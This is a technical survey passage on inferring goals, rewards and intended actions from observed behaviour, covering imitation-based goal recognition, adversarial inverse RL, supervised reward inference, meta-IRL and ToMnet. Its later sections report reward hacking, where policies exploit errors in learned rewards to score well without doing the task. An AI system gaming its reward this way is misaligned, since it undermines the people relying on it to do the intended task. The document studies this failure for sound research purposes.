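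GAIL and AIRL both need the environment or a simulator during training, because the policy has to generate trajectories for the discriminator to judge. None of the three versions of GRAIL needs it at recognition time. The system runs each policy on the $n$ observed states, compares the predicted actions with the observed actions $a_t$, and picks the goal with the highest score:

$$S_g = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_t \lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2.$$

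The score is the negative average squared error, so it ranks goals but isn't a calibrated probability. To turn it into one, an observer would have to assume how much the agent's actions vary around the prediction. Suppose two equally likely goals differ by 0.02 in average squared error over ten steps. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the better-scoring goal has a probability of over 99.99%, but with a standard deviation of 1 its probability is only 52%. The score also ignores how common each goal is. An assistive robot that should act only when it is fairly sure would need more than this score.

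### How well imitated policies recognise goals

Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL in a grid of 9 by 9 squares, with ten trajectories for each goal, seven for training and three for testing. One test reproduced the story of the walker. The agent always went north and then east to a goal in the northeast, and east and then south to a goal in the southeast, although other routes were equally short. In another test the agent kept to the shortest path but made pointless turns on the spot before each action. These are the average F1 scores over ten runs:

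| Behaviour | Goals | Share seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual routes | 2 | 20–40% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pointless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Pointless turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Pointless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shortest routes | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest routes | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

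The perfect scores in the first row were easy to get, because the agent's habits made it set out in a different direction for each goal. Anyone who had seen the demonstrations could name the goal from its first move. The row still shows that a recogniser can fail badly when its assumed reward leaves out a consistent preference, since GRAQL did no better than guessing between the two goals.

When the agent took shortest routes, without habits such as pointless turns, GRAQL's assumption was correct, and it beat every version of GRAIL in all the tests with two or four goals. Cloning also did worse than GRAQL with six goals. Seven demonstrations cover few of the states in the grid, and a cloned policy has little basis for predicting actions in the rest. To reject a wrong goal, the recogniser has to run that goal's policy on a path towards somewhere else, which may well pass through states the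 demonstrations didn't cover. GAIL and AIRL train by acting in the environment, so their policies have more experience of those states. When the agent did make pointless turns, they may have helped cloning by adding more combinations of position and direction to the demonstrations.

The differences among the imitation methods are uncertain with so little data. With six goals and 30% of the path seen, the 95% confidence interval for cloning on the agent that makes pointless turns is 0.71 to 0.96, which includes the averages for GAIL and AIRL. GRAQL's interval is 0.38 to 0.76.

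Elhadad and colleagues had more data for a simulated robot arm, with 150 training demonstrations for each of four goals. The recognisers saw only the first 2% of each movement. Cloning did best when the researchers added random noise to the arm's actions, with an F1 score up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO's. Cloning was also the fastest to train in the grid, at about 5 seconds per goal, compared with 60 for GAIL, 240 for AIRL and 300 for GRAQL.

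GRAIL learned from earlier demonstrations by the agent, while GRAQL and DRACO had only a goal and a simulator. GRAQL and DRACO's poor results on habitual agents are therefore evidence against assuming a reward in advance, but little evidence about learning one from the same demonstrations. A maximum entropy model like the one for the Pittsburgh taxis, with a feature for the park, could also have learned that the walker goes north first.

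The AIRL version of GRAIL does not test a learned reward, because it recognises goals using only AIRL's policy, not its reward function. AIRL scored slightly below GAIL in all 18 combinations of goals and visibility for the shortest routes and pointless turns. This suggests that also learning a reward did not improve the policy, roughly as Ho and Ermon's theorem would predict in an unchanged environment.

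### What a reward can add

Elhadad and colleagues kept the environment the same and left changes to it for future work. If the city closes the road north of the walker's home, an observer with a reward function for each goal can compute new policies, as with the closed park, and score her actions against them.

This works only if the learned reward describes what the walker wants and not merely what she used to do. The basic form of AIRL does not meet this condition, because when training succeeds, $f(s,a)$ equals $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. If the walker goes north 90% of the time and east otherwise, the reward is −0.1 for north and −2.3 for east. These values restate her old policy, so north gets the higher reward even when the road is closed.

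Fu and colleagues therefore split the function into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward for being in a state, and $h$ estimates the return the agent can expect from that state. A step towards the shop can score well because it leads to a more valuable state, without $g$ having to reward the step. After training, the system keeps $g$ and discards $h$, which depends on the old road layout. When training succeeds, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant if each action's result is certain, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected. Fu and colleagues also prove that a learned reward can give the right policy under all possible dynamics only if it depends on the state alone.

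"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) describes experiments in which a reward learned in one environment is used to train a new policy in another. In one experiment, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around the wall is on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards, when the new policy is trained. Only the policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The policy copied with GAIL and the policies trained on rewards that also depended on the action took the old path, which was now blocked.

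In the other, a four-legged simulated "ant" learns to run, then has its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward made the ant turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, averaged over five runs. The policy from GAIL had been nearly optimal for the healthy ant, but it scored −58.8 and didn't move the disabled ant forwards. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward carried over only in part.

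Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a standard running task for a simulated two-legged cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811.2. An observer may therefore have to choose between a reward that reproduces behaviour accurately under familiar conditions and one that still works under new ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover rewards that depend on the action, such as a penalty for effort.

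Later work supports transfer but adds conditions. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeated the transfer tests with a different training algorithm and again found that the learned reward helped a new policy cope with changed dynamics, without demonstrations from the changed environment. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines which environments allow a transferable reward and how well such rewards work with different reinforcement learning algorithms, and proposes a hybrid method to improve transfer. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still requires the true reward to depend only on the state for AIRL to identify it up to a constant.

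New goals are a problem for a set of imitated policies even when the environment stays the same, because GRAIL needs demonstrations of every goal it has to recognise. Shamir and colleagues also consider GRAQL and DRACO impractical to adapt to new goals, since both have to train another policy for each one. Using AIRL as GRAIL does would not help, because it learns a separate reward for each goal, whereas the taxi model shares road costs across goals. GRAML offers a solution without a shared reward, and needs only one example of a new goal.

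The transfer experiments all score the new policy by how well it does the task. But an observer needs the policy to match what the agent will do after the change, and a policy that does the task well may not match if the agent is slow to adapt or has habits that a state-only reward leaves out. Researchers could test this directly in GRAIL's grid by moving the obstacle after training, computing new policies from AIRL's rewards, and comparing their F1 scores with those of the old imitated policies.

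## How can a network learn to map behaviour directly to a reward, a goal or an action?

GRAIL needs demonstrations of every goal, but a network trained on many tasks at once can also handle new tasks, provided the designer knows the right answer for each training task. Schwarzer and colleagues train networks this way to infer rewards, goals or intended actions, treating behaviour as evidence of what someone wants, whether or not the person is trying to get it. For example, someone might point at a shelf to show where a cup belongs, without trying to put it there. An observer who has watched many people point, and has learned where each cup belonged, can work out where this one should go.

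IRL infers reward from behaviour using a behaviour model, while supervised inference learns the mapping from behaviour to reward directly from examples. Schwarzer and colleagues do without a behaviour model partly because people make many kinds of mistake at once, including some that no existing model covers.

### The network

For each task, the network receives a set of trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$. Each is a sequence of observations, such as the positions of a robot's hand over time, with no record of the actions. A transformer turns each trajectory into a list of 100 numbers. A set transformer, whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, then combines these lists into one list of 256 numbers, the task embedding $\psi$. Combining trajectories matters when no single one identifies the task, for example because the hand often jerks in random directions.

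To infer the reward in a state $s$, a small network encodes the state as another 100 numbers, and a final small network combines them with the task embedding:

$$\psi = f(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N), \qquad \hat r(s) = g(s, \psi).$$

This division saves a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning needs the reward at each of several million steps, but the system processes the trajectories once per task and repeats only the small, fast part at each step.

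Schwarzer and colleagues also replaced the set transformer with a simple sum of the trajectory encodings. In a reaching task with noisy demonstrations, the set transformer improved reward and action inference only slightly over the sum when there were many demonstrations. Goal inference, however, did very badly with a sum of 100 encodings. The researchers suspect that the totals became too large to control, which matters more for goals because the pooled numbers are themselves the predicted coordinates.

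### Three kinds of label

Let $T$ be the trajectories for a randomly chosen task and $S$ a randomly chosen state. Supervised reward inference (SRI) learns from the task's known reward function $R$, supervised goal inference (SGI) from its known goal $Z$, and supervised action inference (SAI) from a policy $\Pi$ that does the task well. With squared error as the loss, the three training problems are

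$$\text{SRI:}\quad \min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\big(g(S, f(T)) - R(S)\big)^2\big]$$
$$\text{SGI:}\quad \min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f(T) - Z \rVert^2\big]$$
$$\text{SAI:}\quad \min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(S, f(T)) - \Pi(S) \rVert^2\big].$$

In each step of SRI training, the program picks 16 tasks, computes an embedding for each from some of its trajectories, and predicts the reward at that task's labelled states. It then adjusts all parts of the network together to reduce the error. SAI works the same way but predicts actions instead of rewards. SGI doesn't need $g$ or any sampled states, because a task has only one goal.

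The experiments use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The standard training set has 1,280 tasks, and the methods need very different numbers of labels for it:

| | SRI | SGI | SAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Reward in a sampled state | Goal position | Intended action in a sampled state |
| Numbers per label | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Labels per task | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Labels in total | 12.8 million | 1,280 | 12.8 million |
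| Source of the labels | The simulator's reward function | The simulator's goal setting | Scripted policies that do the task |
| Needed afterwards | Reinforcement learning | A policy that accepts a goal | Nothing more |

The labelled states don't have to come from the trajectories, and often they shouldn't. Someone who only gestures towards a destination never lifts the object, so the gestures contain no states in which the robot is carrying it. But a policy that does the task will spend much of its time carrying the object, so the inferred reward has to be accurate in those states. For the pick-and-place task, Schwarzer and colleagues took 80% of the labelled states from an arm reaching in random directions and 20% from a scripted policy carrying the object to random places. Because the places were random, these states gave no clue to the goal.

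The network must also receive everything the reward depends on. Meta-World's reward depends partly on where the hand and the object started, which the standard description of the state leaves out, so the researchers added these positions to the reward network's input.

In one test, the arm reaches for the mirror image of the goal, which shows how SAI's labels differ from those of behavioural cloning. Suppose the hand starts at $x = 0$, the goal is at $x = 0.2$, and the arm moves towards $x = -0.2$. Cloning trains on the recorded action, a move to the left, whereas SAI trains on a move to the right. If every training task has the same mirroring, the SAI network learns to reverse it. SGI learns to do so from the label $0.2$, and SRI from rewards that are higher near $0.2$ than near $-0.2$.

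After training, the researchers passed SGI's coordinates to Meta-World's scripted policies. Learning a policy from SRI's reward function took 5 million simulated steps for reaching and 10 million for pick-and-place. None of the three predicts the agent's next action, because their labels describe what would serve the goal.

The methods also respond differently to ambiguous behaviour. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers. Suppose the behaviour fits a goal at $x = -0.2$ and one at $x = 0.2$ equally well. SGI predicts $x = 0$, where there is no goal. If the hand is at $x = 0$, SAI averages a move left and a move right, so the hand stays still. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, SRI predicts 0.5 at each of the two possible goals, and a policy trained on this reward goes to one of them.

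Different labels would solve this problem for SGI. Schwarzer and colleagues mention that the goal could be an index into a list of tasks, with a 1 for the true task and a 0 for each of the others. The average of these labels for a given behaviour is the probability of each task, so the network would predict the goal posterior.

### The optimality theorem

Averaging works for rewards in general, and Schwarzer and colleagues base a theorem on it. As the number of training tasks grows, the reward that SRI infers converges to the posterior mean reward $\bar R$, the average of all possible reward functions weighted by their probability given the behaviour. The policies that are optimal for the inferred reward then approach the highest expected return that anyone could achieve from the same behaviour. The theorem assumes that:

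- the sets of states, observations and actions are compact, which for lists of coordinates means that they are bounded and include their boundaries;
- rewards are bounded, and either the discount factor is below 1 or rewards stop after a fixed number of steps;
- the set of possible network parameters is compact, and a small change in the state or the behaviour changes the prediction only slightly, with the same limit for every choice of parameters;
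- the posterior mean reward is continuous, some choice of parameters reproduces it exactly, and training finds the parameters with the lowest squared error on the data;
- the behaviour and rewards in training come from the same distribution as those in use, and the sampled states cover the whole state space.

The proof begins with the regression. For a given state and behaviour, the expected squared error of a prediction $x$ is

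$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x - R)^2\big] = (x - \bar R)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R).$$

The variance doesn't depend on $x$, so the best prediction is $\bar R$. Training minimises the average error on a finite sample, but with enough tasks this average is close to the expected error for every choice of parameters at once. The trained network therefore approaches $\bar R$. The limit on how quickly predictions can change then makes the largest error over all states and behaviours shrink to zero, even if the number of labelled states per task doesn't grow.

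Next, the proof shows that a policy that maximises the return under $\bar R$ also maximises the expected return under the uncertain reward $R$. The policy can't observe which reward function is the true one, so the states it visits don't depend on the answer. The average over reward functions can therefore move inside the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(S_t);\, \pi\Big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(S_t);\, \pi\Big].$$

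Suppose a woman gestures towards a tray of drinks, and a robot has to fetch her one. From the gesture, she is equally likely to want coffee or tea. She would also accept water.

| Drink | Reward if she wants coffee | Reward if she wants tea | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Tea | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Water | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Water is the best choice under the average reward, although it isn't her favourite under either reward function. It earns 6 in either case, while coffee earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an expected reward of 5. If a clearer gesture raised the probability that she wants coffee to 0.7, the averages would be 7 for coffee, 3 for tea and 6 for water, and the robot should bring coffee.

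The average also depends on the scale of the labels. If the designer doubled every reward for people who want coffee, each person's ranking of the drinks would stay the same, but the averages would become 10, 5 and 9, and the robot would bring coffee. Rewards for different tasks therefore need a common scale. The robot could do better by asking her, but the theorem applies only to policies that get no further information about the reward.

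The last step bounds the cost of errors. If the inferred reward is wrong by at most $\delta$ in every state, the predicted return of any policy is wrong by at most $C\delta$, where

$$C = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The inferred reward may overestimate the chosen policy's value by up to $C\delta$ and underestimate the best policy's value by the same amount, so choosing by it loses at most $2C\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.01 in every state leads to a loss of at most 0.2.

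### Limits of the theorem

The result is largely a guarantee that regression works when the network is flexible enough, the data is unlimited and training succeeds. It doesn't give the number of tasks needed for a given accuracy. It also covers only SRI, and the two-goal example shows that the same argument would fail for SGI with coordinates as labels.

With finite data, a network can have a tiny average error but a large maximum error, and the bound depends on the maximum. In the Meta-World experiments, rewards range from −3 to 3. Suppose a network is right in 9,999 of 10,000 states and 3 too high in the last one. Its mean squared error is only 0.0009. But $\delta$ is 3, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 60, which is the entire range of possible returns. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it searches for states with a high predicted reward, including those where the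 prediction is wrong.

Real training may also fail to find the best parameters, or the network may be too small to represent the right reward. In the pick-and-place task, the reward for success is large and the rewards for approaching and grasping the object are small. Schwarzer and colleagues found that their network fitted the success reward at the expense of the others, and policies trained on the learned reward often never grasped the object. They reduced the problem by drawing only 5% of the training states from pick-and-place movements at first and gradually raising the share to 20%. The success reward also jumps at the goal, so if the behaviour reveals the goal exactly, the posterior mean reward jumps too and the theorem's assumption of continuity fails.

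The guarantee applies only to the kinds of behaviour that occurred in training. A network trained entirely on mirrored reaches would send the robot to the wrong side if someone reached straight for the goal. The frequencies of the training tasks also serve as the prior, so a network trained in an office where nearly everyone drinks coffee will interpret a vague gesture as a request for coffee, even in an office of tea drinkers.

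Even under ideal conditions, a Bayes-optimal system can only make the best use of the behaviour it receives. If that behaviour contains no information about the goal, the best inference is the average reward over the training tasks, which may be of little use.

### Learning across tasks without reward labels

Meta-IRL also learns from many tasks so that it can infer a new reward from very few demonstrations, but it doesn't need any reward labels. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that useful rewards have much in common. Almost any task for a robot in a house, for example, includes avoiding obstacles. Their method looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which a reward network can adapt to a new task in a few steps of maximum entropy IRL. It divides the demonstrations of each training task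 into two groups and takes a step on the first:

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}(\theta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations. The method then changes $\theta$ to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{second}}(\phi)$, the loss of the adapted parameters on the second group. This trains the network to do well after adapting rather than to fit one reward to every task. The starting point acts as a prior, because a few steps can reach only reward functions near it.

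Xu and colleagues tested this in simulated houses. The network received five demonstrations of each new task and inferred a reward from first-person images, and the researchers checked whether the best policy for that reward did the task. In familiar houses, the policy succeeded on 52.3% of tasks that involved carrying an object and 90.7% of those that involved only going somewhere. Learning each reward from scratch gave success rates of 42.4% and 87.9%, while training one reward on all the tasks together and then adapting it gave 37.3% and 83.7%. Data from other tasks therefore helped only when training prepared the network to adapt.

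The paper also gives overall success rates in familiar houses of 77.3% for the new method and 65.4% for learning from scratch. The 77.3% appears too high. The other methods' totals imply that about half the tasks were of each type, which would give the new method about 72%.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) learns rewards for multiple tasks from demonstrations that aren't sorted by task. One network infers a task variable $m$ from a single demonstration, and the reward $f(s, a, m)$ and the policy both take $m$ as input. Training follows AIRL, with an extra term that favours rewards that produce trajectories from which $m$ can be inferred. Without this term, the reward network could ignore $m$ and learn one average reward for all tasks.

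Like SRI, the design has an encoder for behaviour and a reward network that uses its output. The two differ mainly in that SRI learns from known rewards, while Yu and colleagues' method learns from demonstrations alone. In one test, their system received a demonstration of a new goal in a maze, and then the researchers moved the barrier. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, compared with −5.4 for an expert. Policies that imitated the demonstration scored about −29, because they still took the old way round. With the barrier in its original place, imitation did about as well as the new method. The test extends the maze result of Fu and colleagues to goals that never appeared in training.

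Both methods assume that demonstrators nearly maximise their reward. If every demonstrator reached for the mirror image of the goal, the methods would infer that the mirror image was the goal, however many tasks they learned from, because nothing in the demonstrations would show otherwise. SRI can learn about the mirroring because its reward labels are not derived from the behaviour. The choice between SRI and meta-IRL therefore depends mainly on whether it is easier to label rewards for many tasks or to find people who do those tasks well.

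*MAVRL* (2026) describes another way to train an encoder without knowing the true rewards. The encoder approximates the posterior over reward functions given several types of human feedback. Combining them with Bayes' rule requires the probability of each type of feedback given the reward, so the designer still has to assume how people's feedback depends on what they want.

### Predicting agents from their past episodes

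An observer can also train a network to predict what an agent will do. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built such a network in *Machine Theory of Mind* and called it ToMnet, after "theory of mind", the ability to represent the desires, beliefs and intentions of others. It has three parts. A character network encodes the agent's past episodes and adds up the results, a mental state network encodes the current episode so far, and a prediction network combines both encodings with the current state.

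ToMnet predicts the agent's next action, which objects it will take by the end of the episode, and how often it will visit each place. The loss for the next action is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = -\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}),$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent took and the two $e$ terms are the outputs of the character and mental state networks. The other predictions have similar losses. All the labels come from recordings of what the agent did next, so nobody has to know its reward or how to do its task well. For the same reason, ToMnet learns to predict mistakes, which SAI learns to correct. The object an agent takes is also not always its goal, since an agent that can't see may bump into something it didn't want.

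Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on artificial agents in grids of 11 by 11 squares. Each of the simplest agents chose randomly among five actions, with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, most agents strongly favoured a single action. In another, the probabilities were more even. If an agent moves left once, the correct probability that it will move left again is 96% in the first population and 25% in the second. A network trained on one population came close to the correct probabilities for new agents from that population, but did worse on agents from other populations. ToMnet depends on its training population in much the same way as SRI does.

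Other agents planned the best route to one of four objects, usually with a strong preference for one. From a single episode in one maze, ToMnet made plausible predictions of the agent's next action, final object and route in another maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues then penalized movement heavily for 20% of the agents, so they mostly took the nearest object. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek that object again from anywhere in the new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take a nearby one again. ToMnet learned to distinguish preferring an object from avoiding movement by training on varied agents, without being given a formula for either.

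The third test used 240 agents trained by reinforcement learning, half for training ToMnet and half for testing it. Some couldn't see the maze, some could see the nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. These are the losses on the test agents, where lower is better:

| Information besides the current state | Next action | Objects taken | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
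| None | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Past episodes | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Current episode so far | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

If the losses use natural logarithms, the probability that ToMnet typically gave to the actual next action rose from about 33% to 48% when it had both past episodes and the current one. Past episodes accounted for nearly all the improvement in predicting objects, probably because an agent's preferred object stayed the same across episodes. The current episode helped more with predicting the next action.

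Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested whether ToMnet could predict actions based on false beliefs. Agents had to visit one place before going to their preferred object, and the objects sometimes swapped positions when the agent reached that first place. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, but the agents could see only nearby squares. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would change course after a swap they could see and would head for the object's old location after one they couldn't. However, it also predicted small reactions to some swaps that were out of sight. The results were similar when the training data contained no swaps. An observer using a reward function would need an explicit model of what each agent could see to make the same predictions.

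A further version of ToMnet also learned to predict where agents believed the objects were, using labels from an extra output that the researchers had built into the agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this approach will scale in its current form, because an observer rarely has direct access to what others believe.

The study compared ToMnet with versions that lacked some of its parts, and with exact Bayesian predictions for the random agents, but not with IRL or inverse planning. It therefore shows that a network can learn to predict how new agents behave without inferring a reward, but not that it predicts better than a reward model. The agents were much simpler than people, and the test agents had learned in the same way as the training agents.

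Later systems have combined ToMnet's approach with explicit labels or outputs. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network for the cooking game Overcooked predicts a partner's intention, such as picking up an onion, from a fixed list. It trains on the true intentions, which the game supplies, so it is close to SGI. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that maps trajectories to separate probabilities for an agent's beliefs and desires, so researchers can change one and test the effect.

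## Which is the best thing to infer: the reward, the goal or the action?

In the pick-and-place experiments of Schwarzer and colleagues, inferring the reward (SRI), the goal (SGI) or the intended action (SAI) worked about equally well when there was plenty of training data. With little data, SRI often failed. SGI and SAI still worked, but they relied on scripted policies that could already do the task. A designer may still prefer to infer a reward if conditions are likely to change or if nobody can supply good actions.

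### The robot-arm tests

In the reach task, a simulated arm has to move its hand to a target position. In pick-and-place, it has to grasp an object and carry it to a target position. Computer programs generated all the behaviour, most of which was deliberately bad.

In the noisy version, each demonstration lasts 150 steps, and at each step the hand moves toward either the goal or a random place. At one noise level it moves toward a random place 87% of the time, so only about 20 steps per demonstration are aimed at the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues report that SRI performed well at this level even with a single demonstration.

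In the offset version, the hand goes straight to the wrong place. If $g$ is the goal and $o$ a fixed point near the middle of the table, the hand's horizontal target is

$$t = o + \alpha(g - o).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the hand goes only half as far from the middle as it should. With $\alpha = -1$, it goes to the mirror image of the goal. A network can learn to undo either offset. With $\alpha = 0$, the hand heads for the same horizontal position whatever the goal, so a network can't infer from the hand's target where the goal lies on the table.

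In the hardest version, the hand draws a circle around the mirror image of the goal. The arm can't always reach the far side of the circle, so averaging the hand's positions doesn't give the centre. In the last kind of behaviour, the pick-and-place gesture, the hand only reaches towards the object's destination for 50 steps.

The researchers trained on 1,280 tasks unless they were testing smaller datasets, and ran each test 30 times with new data. They measured how close the arm got to the goal on average over an episode of 500 steps:

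$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{t=1}^{500}\Big(1 - \frac{d_t}{d_0}\Big).$$

Here $d_0$ is the initial distance to the goal and $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$, measured from the hand in the reach task and from the object in pick-and-place. An object that never moves scores 0, while one that moves steadily to the goal in 100 steps and stays there scores 0.9. The score therefore depends on speed as well as accuracy, and it is negative if the hand or object is mostly further from the goal than at the start.

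### Inferring a task from gestures

These are the results for gestures in pick-and-place:

| Method | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 0.822 | 0.051 |
| SGI | 0.790 | 0.002 |
| SAI | 0.791 | 0.003 |
| Cloning, GAIL and AIRL | about 0 | 0.001 or less |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 0.903 | 0.011 |

The three supervised methods did nearly as well as training on the true reward, even though the arm in the demonstrations never moved the object. The three methods' scores are too close to rank, because SRI led by about 0.03 and the standard error of that difference is about 0.05.

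SRI's results varied much more between runs than those of the other two methods. Its average and standard error would result if 27 of the 30 runs scored about 0.91 and the other three never moved the object. If so, SRI usually did as well as training on the true reward and occasionally failed completely. This is only an inference from the averages, but it fits the researchers' report that some policies trained on inferred rewards never grasped the object.

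SGI and SAI scored almost the same in every run, probably because both depended on the same scripted policy. The arm dropped the object when it moved too fast, so the researchers capped the policy's pick-and-place commands at 30% of the usual maximum. This slowed the arm, which lowers the score even when the object ends up in exactly the right place.

### Learning from fewer tasks

Schwarzer and colleagues varied the amount of training data with the hardest behaviour, in which the hand circles the mirror image of the goal. SRI and SAI received between 100 and 10,000 labelled states per task, while SGI always received one goal position per task. These are some of the scores:

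| Training tasks | Labels per task for SRI and SAI | Reach: SRI | Reach: SGI | Reach: SAI | Pick-and-place: SRI | Pick-and-place: SGI | Pick-and-place: SAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.927 | 0.859 | 0.018 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.812 | 0.927 | 0.807 | 0.502 | 0.764 | 0.744 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.866 | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.768 | 0.757 | 0.773 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.860 | 0.972 | 0.962 | 0.614 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
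| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.784 | 0.765 | 0.795 |

With 80 tasks and 100 labels for each, SRI's pick-and-place score was no better than leaving the object where it was. SGI scored 0.764 with 80 goal positions, about as good as SRI's score with 12.8 million reward labels.

SRI scored 0.502 with 80 tasks and 10,000 labels each. The standard error of 0.085 suggests that roughly half the runs succeeded and the rest failed, rather than every run getting halfway.

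Adding tasks helped SRI more than adding labels to each task. It did better on both reaching and pick-and-place with 320,000 labels spread over 320 tasks than with 800,000 labels over 80 tasks. More labels for one task help the network learn the reward for one goal, but it needs many tasks to learn how behaviour relates to goals. However, each extra task requires more recorded behaviour, which may take more resources to collect than the labels.

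### Why small errors in a reward can ruin a policy

Schwarzer and colleagues attribute SRI's failures with little data to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward to score well without doing the task. A slightly wrong reward can make a completely different policy optimal. Errors in goals and actions usually do less damage. For example, if the hand starts 20 cm from the goal and SGI's prediction is off by 2 cm, the hand stops 2 cm from the goal and loses about 0.1 points.

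A calculation shows how little it takes to mislead a policy in pick-and-place. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −3 and 3. Suppose placing the object takes 50 steps and raises the reward from the minimum to the maximum from then on. At the start, this gain is worth

$$6 \times \frac{0.9^{50}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 0.31.$$

Now suppose the network overestimates the reward by 0.1 in a nearby state where the hand can hover. Staying there is worth an extra $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. If these were the only rewards, hovering would have a higher return than placing the object.

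The simulator's reward function avoids this problem by also giving small rewards for approaching and grasping the object, but SRI's network fitted these rewards poorly. SRI therefore needed the gradual increase in pick-and-place training states described earlier, while SAI did not. SGI and SAI also needed only 500 passes through the training data, compared with 2,000 for SRI, because reinforcement learning couldn't exploit their small errors.

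Reward hacking also occurred where the labelled states didn't cover everything a policy might try. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. In one test, an agent was rewarded for staying in the inner of two rooms. The policy trained alongside the learned reward mostly stayed in the inner room, so the data covered little of the outer room, and the reward network sometimes wrongly gave states there a very high reward. When the researchers froze the learned reward and trained new policies on it, some did much worse than the original policy. Averaging five reward networks prevented these failures.

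McKinney and colleagues also found that a better original policy can produce a worse reward. In a simulated running task, training the original policy for longer between rounds of data collection improved its performance, but new policies trained on the final reward performed worse. The extra training may have left too few examples of bad running in the data. A new policy starts out running badly, so it needs a reward that is accurate for bad running.

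A common protection against reward hacking is to keep the policy close to the demonstrations. This won't work if the demonstrations are gestures, because the robot has to do something the gestures never show. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the policy close to the labelled states instead, or repeatedly training a policy and labelling the states it visits. They did not test either idea.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests something close to the second idea, but starts from hand-written rewards. One such reward, for high average speed, can lead self-driving cars to block motorway entrances. The method trains a policy on the faulty reward, collects preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward. It then trains a new policy and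 repeats the process. The correction stays small where the original reward already ranked two trajectories correctly, and elsewhere it mainly lowers the reward of the worse one.

This took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although a simulated judge made the comparisons. Repairing an inferred reward this way would require a judge who knows what the person wanted, so a gesture alone would no longer be enough. The designer could make the corrections on the training tasks, where the true reward is known, but those corrections might not carry over to new tasks.

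### Errors in actions can grow too

A robot that follows predicted actions doesn't always degrade gradually either. If each step makes an existing error 10% larger, the error grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system it controls naturally damps disturbances. The imitator is trained without knowledge of how the system responds to its actions, so a correction that would steady one system may destabilise another that looks the same in the demonstrations.

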